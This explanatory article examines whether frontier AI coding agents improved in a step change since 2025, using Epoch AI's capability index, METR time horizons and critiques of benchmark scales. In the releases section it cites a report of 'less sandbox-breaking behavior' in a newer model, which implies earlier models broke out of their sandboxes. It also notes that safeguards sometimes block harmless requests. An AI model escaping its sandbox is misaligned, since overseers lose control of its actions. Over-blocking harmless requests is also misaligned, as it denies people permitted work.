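# Step Change or Steady Progress? How Frontier AI Models Have Improved at Coding and Agentic Work Since 2025

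## The dispute and the models it concerns

AI coding agents are programs that use a large language model to read, write and test software with little supervision. Since late 2025, the people who use them and the people who measure them have disagreed about whether they improved suddenly or at much the same pace as before. In February 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison 2026). Programmers most often credit the change to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. But Opus 4.5 scores no higher than GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, on a broad index of AI ability computed by the research group Epoch AI (149.97 against 150.00 in the September 2026 data).

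The two models are no longer tied. By November 2026, Claude Opus 4.5's score had risen to 152 while GPT-5's had stayed at 150, according to Epoch AI's profiles of each model, *Claude Opus 4.5* and *GPT-5*. The two-point gap is still smaller than expected, because the best models have gained about 14 points a year on this index, or about four points over the three and a half months between the two releases.

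### Models, agents and what they cost

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given date. Models lose that status quickly. When GPT-5 came out, it ranked first of the 136 models that Epoch AI was tracking, but by November 2026 it ranked 71st of 242.

On its own, such a model only turns text into more text. A coding agent puts the model in a loop with tools. A developer types a request, say to fix a payment form that rejects valid cards. The software sends the model that request with a list of the tools it may use, and the model replies with an instruction to use one, such as opening a file. The software carries out the instruction and sends back the result, and the model picks its next action. This repeats until the model treats the job as finished. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* describes Anthropic's first coding agent, Claude Code, as able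 to search and read code, edit files, write and run tests and use command-line tools. Anthropic said that in early testing Claude Code finished tasks in a single pass that would take a person 45 minutes or more.

The harness is the tools, standing instructions, memory and default settings around the model in that loop. Claude Code is Anthropic's harness and Codex is OpenAI's. Companies can change a harness without changing the model, but they also adapt the two to each other, which makes it hard to tell which one caused an improvement. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and long jobs used to fail when the window filled up. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes a remedy called compaction, in which Codex prunes the session's history as the window fills, keeps what matters most and continues working. OpenAI also trained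 the model to work across compactions, and reported seeing it work on tasks for more than 24 hours. A programmer who found in late 2025 that long jobs had begun to finish could not easily tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from Codex.

Developers who use a model directly pay by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. They pay one rate for input, the text the model reads, and a higher rate for output, the text it writes, including its reasoning. Opus 4.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so a session that read 200,000 tokens and wrote 20,000 would cost $1.00 for input and $0.50 for output. Agents reread their growing history at every step, so companies discount input they have recently processed. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens, or $0.40 at the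 discounted rate. Many programmers never see these prices because they pay for a monthly subscription with usage limits. For them, a price change alters how long they can work before reaching the limit.

A token price does not determine the cost of a job, because models differ in how many tokens they use for it. OpenAI set GPT-6.2 Astra's input and output prices 20 percent below those of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it reported that the cost fell by more than two-thirds on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work.

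Much of that spending depends on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. More thinking takes more time and money. Claude 3.7 Sonnet let developers cap the number of thinking tokens. Opus 4.6 came with four levels (low, medium, high and max), and Anthropic set the default at high while warning that the model's longer thinking could add cost and delay on simple tasks. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* that, at medium effort, Opus 4.5 matched the best score of Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model released two months earlier, on a standard coding test while writing 76 percent fewer output tokens. At the highest effort, it beat Sonnet 4.5 by 4.3 percentage points and still wrote 48 percent fewer tokens.

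One model therefore has several scores, and a comparison can easily mix a change of model with a change of setting. On that same test, OpenAI reported 77.9 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 73.7 percent for the model it replaced, but it ran the new model at "extra high" effort and the old one at "high". The new model also scored higher when both ran at medium effort, and it used 30 percent fewer thinking tokens. The improvement was real, but the 4.2-point gap doesn't separate it from the effect of the higher effort setting.

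SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. It consists of 500 real problems from software projects, and a model's score is the share it solves. Any single benchmark eventually saturates, meaning that the best models solve nearly all of it and it can no longer distinguish between them. Partly for that reason, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI cautions that, because the index combines many benchmarks, a specialised model may score low on it and still be very capable in its own field.

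GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are a mild case of this. GPT-5 solved 22 percent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and Opus 4.5 solved 5 percent. But on SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 scored 77 percent and GPT-5 scored 74 percent. Opus 4.5 could therefore have been the better programmer despite nearly tying GPT-5 on the index, though a three-point lead is small compared with the difference Karpathy described between "didn't work" and "work".

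### The releases

Anthropic sells its models in tiers, with Sonnet below Opus and, since June 2026, Opus below Fable. OpenAI's tiers have shifted. Sol was the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, but by November OpenAI was offering Sol as its efficient everyday model, with Astra above it. Comparing one Sol model with the next therefore means comparing models from different tiers.

Most of the dates below come from the companies' announcements and from Epoch AI. The month for GPT-6 Astra comes from Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

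| Date | Release | Company | Relevance to the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude Code | Anthropic | The company's first coding agent, in limited preview |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | First on the ECI at release |
| 19 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | Built for long coding jobs; became the default in Codex |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | The model most often credited with the change |
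| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | General model, released in the month Karpathy named |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Same token price as Opus 4.5 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | Joined the coding and general lines in one model |
| Early April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Limited distribution only |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | First general release of a Mythos-level model |
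| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Strongest of three GPT-5.6 models |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Close to Fable 5 at half the price |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | First of the Astra models |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Near Fable's level in a cheaper tier |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Fewer blocked requests than Fable 5.1 |
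| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Lower token prices, fewer output tokens per task |

The announcements do little to distinguish large advances from small ones. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called the model "a significant leap in intelligence". Anthropic called Opus 4.5 "a step forward in what AI systems can do". *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) called GPT-5.2 OpenAI's most capable series yet for professional knowledge work, and eight weeks later *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) called its model the most capable agentic coding model to date.

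Anthropic distributed Mythos Preview only on a strictly limited basis, as DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* recounts. In June it released the successor as Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share an underlying model, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with some safeguards lifted, while Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that hand risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happens in under 5 percent of sessions and conceded that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests.

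The arrangement continued with version 5.2, though Anthropic recorded about 55 percent fewer filter blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Opus 4.8, a model from the previous May, still answers requests to Fable 5.2 for penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on computer systems. Fable and Mythos models of the same version differ in ability only because of their safeguards.

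### The competing accounts

Five explanations of this record are in circulation. More than one can be true at once, for different users or different months.

Karpathy and Simon Willison, the programmer who created the data tool Datasette, believe the models themselves changed at identifiable moments. Karpathy names December 2025, with "a number of asterisks". Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, counts three: coding agents in November 2025, Fable and comparable models in June and July 2026, and 3D modelling and game development in September and October. He has not decided whether Fable 5.2 is a fourth. If they are right, a good enough measure of coding ability would show breaks at about those dates.

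Epoch AI finds that progress sped up in September 2024 with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the top score on the ECI has risen in a nearly straight line at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. On this account, progress was no faster in November 2025 than in the months around it, which leaves open why so many programmers noticed a change then.

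A threshold effect would explain how both the straight line and the programmers could be right. If an agent makes so many mistakes that checking and correcting it takes as long as doing the work, a modest improvement can make it useful, and the person using it will notice a jump that doesn't appear in the measurements. Willison's experience fits this account. He had not used Claude Code every day because he had to correct it too often, and Opus 4.5 was the first model that generally gave him the right result by default. He calls that an inflection point in ability, but he would have had the same experience whether the model had improved a lot or only enough to cross that threshold.

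Users who complain that a new version does worse than the old one see gains mixed with regressions, and Epoch AI's data contains cases that look similar. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 in its March 2025 version, 143.0 in May and 145.8 in June. Grok 4.3 Beta, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 149.2 in April 2026, three points below Grok 4.20 from two months earlier. The margins of error overlap in both cases, so neither proves a decline. Even if models improve overall, a release can get worse at a few things, and a programmer who depends on one of them will reasonably call it a step back.

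The remaining account is that people have mistaken a change in price or product for a change in the model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued the product half in *Coding as the epicenter of AI progress*, a September 2025 essay in Interconnects. He had used Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, three harnesses that could all run Claude Sonnet 4, and found wide gaps in quality between them. He also described an "immediate massive jump" when he updated the Codex software that he had been using with a new model. Lambert wrote two months before Opus 4.5, so his experience shows that a harness can produce an apparent jump, but not that one did so in November. He was not dismissing recent progress, since he also regarded command-line agents as the largest increase in AI coding ability in years.

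The argument about price rests on two other changes Anthropic made on 24 November. It cut the price of its Opus models by two-thirds, as The Decoder reported, and removed the special caps on Opus in Claude Code. Subscribers on its more expensive plans could now use Opus roughly as much as they had been able to use Sonnet. For programmers who had been using Sonnet to save money, switching to the new release meant getting a new model and moving up a tier on the same day. Part of the improvement may have been available for months at a price few wanted to pay.

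## What a step change would mean, and why the measuring scale matters

Karpathy dated the change in coding agents to December 2025, and Epoch AI's index shows no break then. Both can be right, because people use "step change" to mean a jump in ability, a lasting rise in the rate of progress, or a jump in how useful the models are. Whether a graph shows any of these depends on its vertical scale, and the two common scales make the same year of progress look gradual or explosive.

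### Three meanings of "step"

Suppose a score, y, measures the ability of the best available model. Two kinds of step fit into one equation:

y = a + bt + d·1[t ≥ T] + e(t − T)·1[t ≥ T]

Here t is time, a is the starting score, b is the usual rate of progress, and T is the date of the supposed step. The term 1[t ≥ T] equals 0 before that date and 1 from then on. If d and e are both zero, progress follows a straight line.

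In a level shift, d is positive and e is zero. Suppose the index has been rising at 14 points a year and a new model scores 7 points above the trend line. Users get half a year's progress at once, and scores then rise at the old rate from the higher level. To show a level shift, a model would have to beat the old line by more than the margin of error, and its successors would have to stay about as far above it. If they fall back to the old line, the first model was ahead of schedule or scored high by chance.

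In a change of slope, e is not zero, and the change can't be seen on release day. If the rate rose from 14 to 21 points a year, scores would be less than 2 points above the old line after three months. That is too little to distinguish from noise, since models 3 points apart can have overlapping margins of error. After a year the gap would be 7 points, the same as in the level shift, so telling the two apart would require the scores in between. Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up with the first reasoning models in September 2024 is a claim about e.

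Describing a threshold effect requires a second curve that shows how useful a model is at each level of y. Ability can rise at its ordinary rate, with d and e both zero, while usefulness jumps because the model has passed some practical limit. Evidence of such a jump has to come from outside the scores, for example from which tasks people hand over to the models. Since different jobs have different limits, users will probably report the jump at different releases.

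The choice of T matters too. An analyst who picks the most step-like date in a scattered series will usually find a step. Karpathy and Willison chose their dates from experience with the tools, so testing the scores at those dates is fairer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, includes a method for detecting rapid accelerations. Epoch AI notes that the method handles only a single breakpoint, whereas real accelerations may be more continuous.

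Comparing d and e, which are amounts of y, makes sense only if a unit of y is the same size everywhere on the scale. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* describes the common habit of plotting benchmark scores over time and then doing mathematics on the plot to find speed-ups and inflection points. Those calculations depend on the same assumption.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A plain average would not work, because models take different sets of tests. Epoch AI instead borrows Item Response Theory, which educators developed to compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. These predict a score:

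expected score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent.

The slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark separates models well only if they are near its difficulty.

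Nobody knows C, D or α beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them together by finding the values that best reproduce the scores it has collected. This works because some models have taken more than one test. If models that score 80 percent on an old test score 20 percent on a new one, the new test must be harder. Epoch AI can then compare a recent model that took only the new test with an older model that took only the old one. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent to qualify. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so it doesn't assume a straight-line trend over time.

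The index's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other model's margin of error is the uncertainty in its position relative to those two. Epoch AI also refits the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's score can change even though the model is the same. This is how Opus 4.5's score could rise between September and November 2026, while GPT-5's stayed at 150 by definition.

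The size of a unit comes from the logistic curve. Turning the formula around gives α(C − D) = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score. For a benchmark with a slope of 1:

| Score | Odds of success | Capability minus difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0.37 | −1 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 73% | 2.7 | 1 |
| 88% | 7.3 | 2 |

A model that improves from 27 to 50 percent gains 23 percentage points, and one that improves from 73 to 88 percent gains 15. On the index the two gains are equal, because each multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. That equality comes from the choice of curve, not from the test results, and another S-shaped curve would give different answers.

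Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not rise linearly with the index. When the index was launched, for instance, a 5-point rise corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale that is easier to picture. It measures the length of task a model can complete by how long the task takes a person. Its current suite draws 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, from three collections. SWAA holds 66 fragments of programming work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. HCAST supplies most of the longer tasks, and RE-Bench adds five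 AI research problems that take an expert about a day.

To measure how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. When METR has no usable times, a researcher estimates the length. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the rest are estimates.

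The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log L))

L is the length of the task, and h and β are fitted for each model. The 50 percent time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is about 71 minutes. Those values are close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may be dependable only on tasks of about an hour.

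A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, and agents usually finish the ones they can do several times faster. A model with that horizon has an even chance of success on tasks of that length overall, but its chance on each task varies. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who knows the code.

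The assumed shape of the curve can lower a model's measured horizon even when its results improve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that when its analyst altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the fitted curve, and it crosses 50 percent at a longer task length. With the failures removed, the curve became steeper and the 80 percent horizon almost doubled.

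METR's equation has the same form as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty. METR measures difficulty by how long tasks take humans, while Epoch AI infers it from scores. METR also gives a slope to each model instead of each benchmark. If Epoch AI's index behaves like the logarithm of a time horizon, steady gains on the index should appear as exponential growth in the horizon measured in hours.

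At 5 points per doubling, a gain of 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days. That roughly agrees with METR's estimates from January 2026, which were 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for only those released since 2024.

### Lewis's argument against every scale

Gregory Lewis (2026) begins *General capability* with this resemblance. Lewis, who wrote the essay as a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the gently rising index and the steep curve of hours are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability.

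He wants an interval scale, on which one unit always represents the same amount. Celsius is an interval scale because going from 1 to 2 degrees is as much warming as going from 2 to 3. Without one, people can rank models, but they can't say that one release was a bigger advance than another, or that progress has sped up.

What a test score shows about ability depends on how closely the score tracks the skill being tested, and how closely that skill tracks what people care about. Both relationships are close in sprinting, where someone who takes twice as long to run 100 metres is about half as fast. In football, running speed is easy to measure and helps a player, but a player who runs 10 percent faster is not 10 percent better at football. When the relationships are loose, scores can still rank ability, but they can't show how large the differences are.

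Raw benchmark scores fail this test because the same rise in score can be trivial in one field and very important in another. An autopilot may be useless until it is within a fraction of a percent of perfect reliability, while an AI that attempts scientific breakthroughs could be extremely valuable even if it succeeds only a few percent of the time.

Lewis compares the ECI to IQ, in which the average of 100 and the spread of 15 points are conventions. The size of the gaps between ECI scores depends on the logistic curve used to calculate them, and other curves fit the data about as well. He cites a comparison in the paper behind the index, where a clipped straight line explained 86.8 percent of the variation and the logistic curve explained 86.4 percent. He considers this a fairly small problem, because a different curve would change individual gaps but not the overall pattern. Even replacing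 each model's score with its rank gives a similar graph, since scores and ranks have a correlation of about 0.97.

In his thought experiment using the rank version, every other company gives up while Anthropic holds one very powerful unreleased model. If Anthropic releases it on 1 January 2027, the top rank goes up by one in about six months, and progress seems to have slowed. If it instead releases a hundred small upgrades, ending with the same model, the top rank goes up by a hundred, and the graph shows an unprecedented burst.

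The ECI doesn't count releases, so splitting a model into a hundred versions would not raise the score. Release timing can still create a false level shift on the graph, though. A chart of generally available models shows Mythos-level ability arriving with Fable 5 in June 2026, although Anthropic had it by April at the latest. Timing also affects how large an advance feels. On the index, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was possibly twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but many people were less impressed by the later advance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests this may be because many more notable models, such as GPT-4o and o3, came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or because the data on the early models is thin.

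Lewis's more serious objection is that people design benchmarks around the models they have. If progress slowed while each new benchmark had a steeper slope and covered a narrower band of ability, scores on each new test could still rise as quickly as before, and the index might keep rising in a straight line. The fitting procedure can distinguish this from steady progress because it also estimates the slopes, but only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching. Without that assumption, the results determine only the order of the models.

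He suspects that something of this kind inflated the acceleration of 2024. Reasoning models arrived that year, along with many new tests of mathematics, coding and multistep reasoning. He calculates that benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. Adding hard coding tests can similarly tilt the index towards coding, so that a model strong in coding rises above the old trend. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* addresses that problem by estimating four abilities for each model instead of one.

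METR's suite may have a seam in the same place. Its easiest quarter consists mostly of very short SWAA tasks, and the measured pace picks up just as models finish those and move on to HCAST. A long task is something like a chain of short ones, which magnifies small improvements. An agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes 20 steps in a row about 12 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, that rises to about 36 percent. Steady improvement at single steps would therefore look faster once the test consisted of long tasks.

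#### Counting in hours

Lewis's most striking example compares METR's 50 percent time horizons for Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) and Opus 4.6 (719 minutes), a difference of 426 minutes. If each extra minute of horizon represents the same amount of capability, then Opus 4.6, released ten weeks after Opus 4.5, was a larger advance than all the progress from the invention of the computer up to and including Opus 4.5.

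The gain looks ordinary in size when counted in doublings. The increase from 293 to 719 minutes is 1.3 doublings, while the increase from the first GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, to Opus 4.5 was about six and a half on METR's January 2026 figures.

The same absurdity would arise for any model in a series that doubles at regular intervals, not just Opus 4.6, because each doubling adds as much as all the earlier ones together. The horizon in plain hours will therefore show a record gain every few months for as long as the trend lasts. Moving the zero point to GPT-2 or GPT-3 leaves the gaps unchanged. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to compress the scale, for instance by taking logarithms, which makes exponential progress roughly linear.

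Lewis thinks the exponential growth in task length may reflect how long people take more than how AI improves. As tasks get harder, the time a person needs grows multiplicatively, and a less able person needs some multiple of an abler person's time. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than the people it hired on tasks taken from maintaining METR's code, so a task's length depends on who does it. If exponential growth in hours meant exponential growth in ability, a child's mathematical ability would also grow exponentially between learning times tables and earning a doctorate.

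He concludes that economic measures are the least bad summary, since money is at least the right unit for economic value. He also thinks people should argue about specific uses where they can.

### What survives the argument

The hours example is less secure than the reasoning behind it. For the gain in hours from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 to exceed all earlier progress, Opus 4.6's horizon must be more than twice Opus 4.5's, or above 9 hours 46 minutes. METR gets 7 hours 11 minutes when it leaves out the publicly available tasks, a change that moves most other models by only 5 to 10 percent. The altered record with no failures on short tasks gave 9 hours, which is also too low. Much of the difference between the two models on the public tasks came from a few RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.6 solved two of these on every attempt, while Opus 4.5 solved them on either none or a quarter of its attempts.

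METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, Understanding AI reported, and METR's David Rein stressed how noisy the estimate was. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The general point doesn't depend on Opus 4.6, because the same oddity appears on METR's original suite, where Opus 4.1 had a horizon of 114 minutes and Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes, although the margin of error for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

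Stretching a scale can't change which model is ahead. Lewis also allows that people can roughly compare large gaps. For example, the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is, even though democracy has no unit. He likewise accepts that capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in an absurd transformation of it, such as the ECI raised to the 250th power. We can therefore conclude that the models of late 2026 are far beyond those of early 2025, but not whether the two-point gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 is small or large.

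Comparing a measure with its own past is also still valid, in a limited way. "The horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles every four" is a claim about tasks and human working time, so whether it is true doesn't depend on what capability is. A smooth change of scale, such as taking logarithms, bends a curve gradually along its whole length and can't create a sharp corner in one particular month. A sharp corner must come from a real change in the models or a discontinuity in the test.

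Agreement between different measures is therefore valuable, provided that they don't all switch from easier to steeper tests at the same point. Epoch AI checked the 2024 acceleration it had found against three other measures. The acceleration appeared in a set of mathematics benchmarks and in time horizons, but not in WeirdML. Lewis replies that the two measures that showed it also moved from easier tests to steeper ones, whereas WeirdML is a single test with a shallow slope. He calls his own evidence far from conclusive, because the fit could have correctly allowed for benchmarks becoming steeper.

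When readers asked Lewis what would count against his view, one suggested refitting the index with other curves, or using only benchmarks older than the model being scored, to see whether the acceleration disappeared. Lewis expected it to survive a change of curve and to shrink only mildly with older benchmarks, though he would not have taken either result as proof. Since even a critic expects the break to survive the obvious checks, a break is still the best reading of the data, and the main doubt is about its size.

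Other comments under Lewis's essay question his standards and his remedy. One reader pointed out that even thermometers based on different physical effects agree only at the points where their makers force them to. Engineers manage anyway by repeatedly checking which measurements predict the outcomes they need. Another reader said that basically everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with Lewis, then noted that if Anthropic's revenue, an example of his preferred economic measure, stayed on its current trend, it would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years. Extrapolating revenue can be just as silly as extrapolating other metrics, even though money has a natural unit.

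For the dispute about late 2025, the more practical danger is a change in the test itself. In January 2026 METR replaced its suite of 170 tasks with the current one of 228, and re-estimated both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which came out 109 days apart. The METR figures allow a simple check of whether Opus 4.5 was ahead of schedule:

| | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 50% horizon | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
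| Opus 4.5, 50% horizon | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Gain in doublings | 1.07 | 0.58 |
| Gain expected in 109 days at the suite's trend since 2023 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

Opus 4.5's gain over GPT-5 was above the trend on the old suite (a positive d in the equation) and below it on the new suite (a negative d). Both differences are far smaller than the margins of error.

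## What the general indices and time horizons show

Two models are too few to confirm or rule out a step, because one estimate that is too high or too low can decide the result. A longer run of releases is a fairer test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight curves to four measures of AI ability and compared how well each curve predicted later models.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

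The first two measures were the ECI, which Epoch AI extended back to GPT-3.5 (March 2022), and the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two for the study. One combines question-by-question results from several mathematics tests, ranging from competition problems to FrontierMath. The other uses only WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, without outside tools.

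Each curve describes a different history of progress, with y as the score and t as the time in years:

| Curve | Formula | Progress it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | One constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump, a new rate, or both |
| Piecewise linear | A line with at most one break | One change, on a date the fit selects |
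| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, p > 1 | Acceleration whose strength depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | A rate that grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Acceleration without limit as t nears t₀ |

A curve with more adjustable parameters can usually match past data more closely, even if it doesn't describe the real trend. Epoch AI therefore scored the curves on their forecasts, using expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models available by June 2024, predicted the scores of later models and recorded the errors. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this until the data ran out. Epoch AI decided beforehand that the main score would be the typical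 error on models released within six months of the cutoff. A much longer window would leave few cases to check, while a much shorter one would barely test forecasting.

Epoch AI ran the test on four versions of each dataset. One kept only the models that set a record on release, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two tracked the best available score day by day. One of these filled the gaps between records with straight lines, which guards against the problem in Lewis's thought experiment, where a company makes progress look faster by splitting one advance into many releases. Epoch AI also dropped observations to see whether the winning curve changed, though it describes this as an approximate check rather than a formal statistical test.

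On the ECI, time horizons and mathematics, curves that allow acceleration beat a single straight line, and separating reasoning models from other models worked best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. In the equation from the previous section, d and e were both positive in late 2024. The conclusion held across all four versions of the data. On WeirdML V2, however, a single straight line gave the best forecasts.

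Epoch AI thinks reasoning is only part of the explanation. Over the same few months, companies began using more computing power on each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. That training works best where software can check the answer, as it often can in programming and mathematics, and the three accelerating measures are concentrated in those fields. WeirdML allows only five attempts and bans tools, and companies haven't trained models for those conditions, which may be why progress there didn't speed up. This explanation is plausible, but Epoch AI came up with it after seeing the result. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

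The study is also of limited use in the dispute about late 2025 because none of its eight curves could represent a second step. The reasoning split has its only break in September 2024, and the piecewise line allows only one break. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves also forecast nearly as well as the split, so Epoch AI says it can't pin down a growth rate. If one of those smooth curves is right, progress was faster in early 2026 than in 2024, even though no single month stands out.

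### The date of the 2024 break

Epoch AI had previously put the break at 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. It took the 17 models that had successively held the top ECI score up to December 2025, tried 5,000 possible break dates, and kept the one where two connected straight lines fitted best. The rate rose from 8.3 points a year before the break (90 percent interval 6 to 11) to 15.5 after it (13 to 18). The interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

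The two dates conflict less than they appear to. The earlier method required the lines to meet, so it couldn't represent a jump. If reasoning models caused a jump, the best-fitting pair of connected lines would start to steepen before it happened. The trends Epoch AI published in September 2026 give an estimate of the size of this effect. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the reasoning trend was at 137.3 and the other trend was at about 132.6. Extended backwards, the reasoning line meets the other in February 2024. A method that requires connected lines would therefore place the break months too early, even if nothing unusual happened before September.

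The slower of these two lines ends in February 2025 because Epoch AI treats every model after GPT-4.5, released that month, as a reasoning model. Nearly all the releases in this dispute belong to the faster line, which rises 14 points a year, so a step change in 2025 or 2026 would have to appear as a departure from that line.

### The popular steps on the ECI

The table compares the releases that people most often call steps with that line, along with a few others for scale.

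| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Trend that day | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | fixed | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | 154.1 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 150.0 | 148.0–152.7 | 154.3 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | 155.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 | 157.1 | −2.2 |
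| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 Jul 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 | 163.7 | −2.1 |

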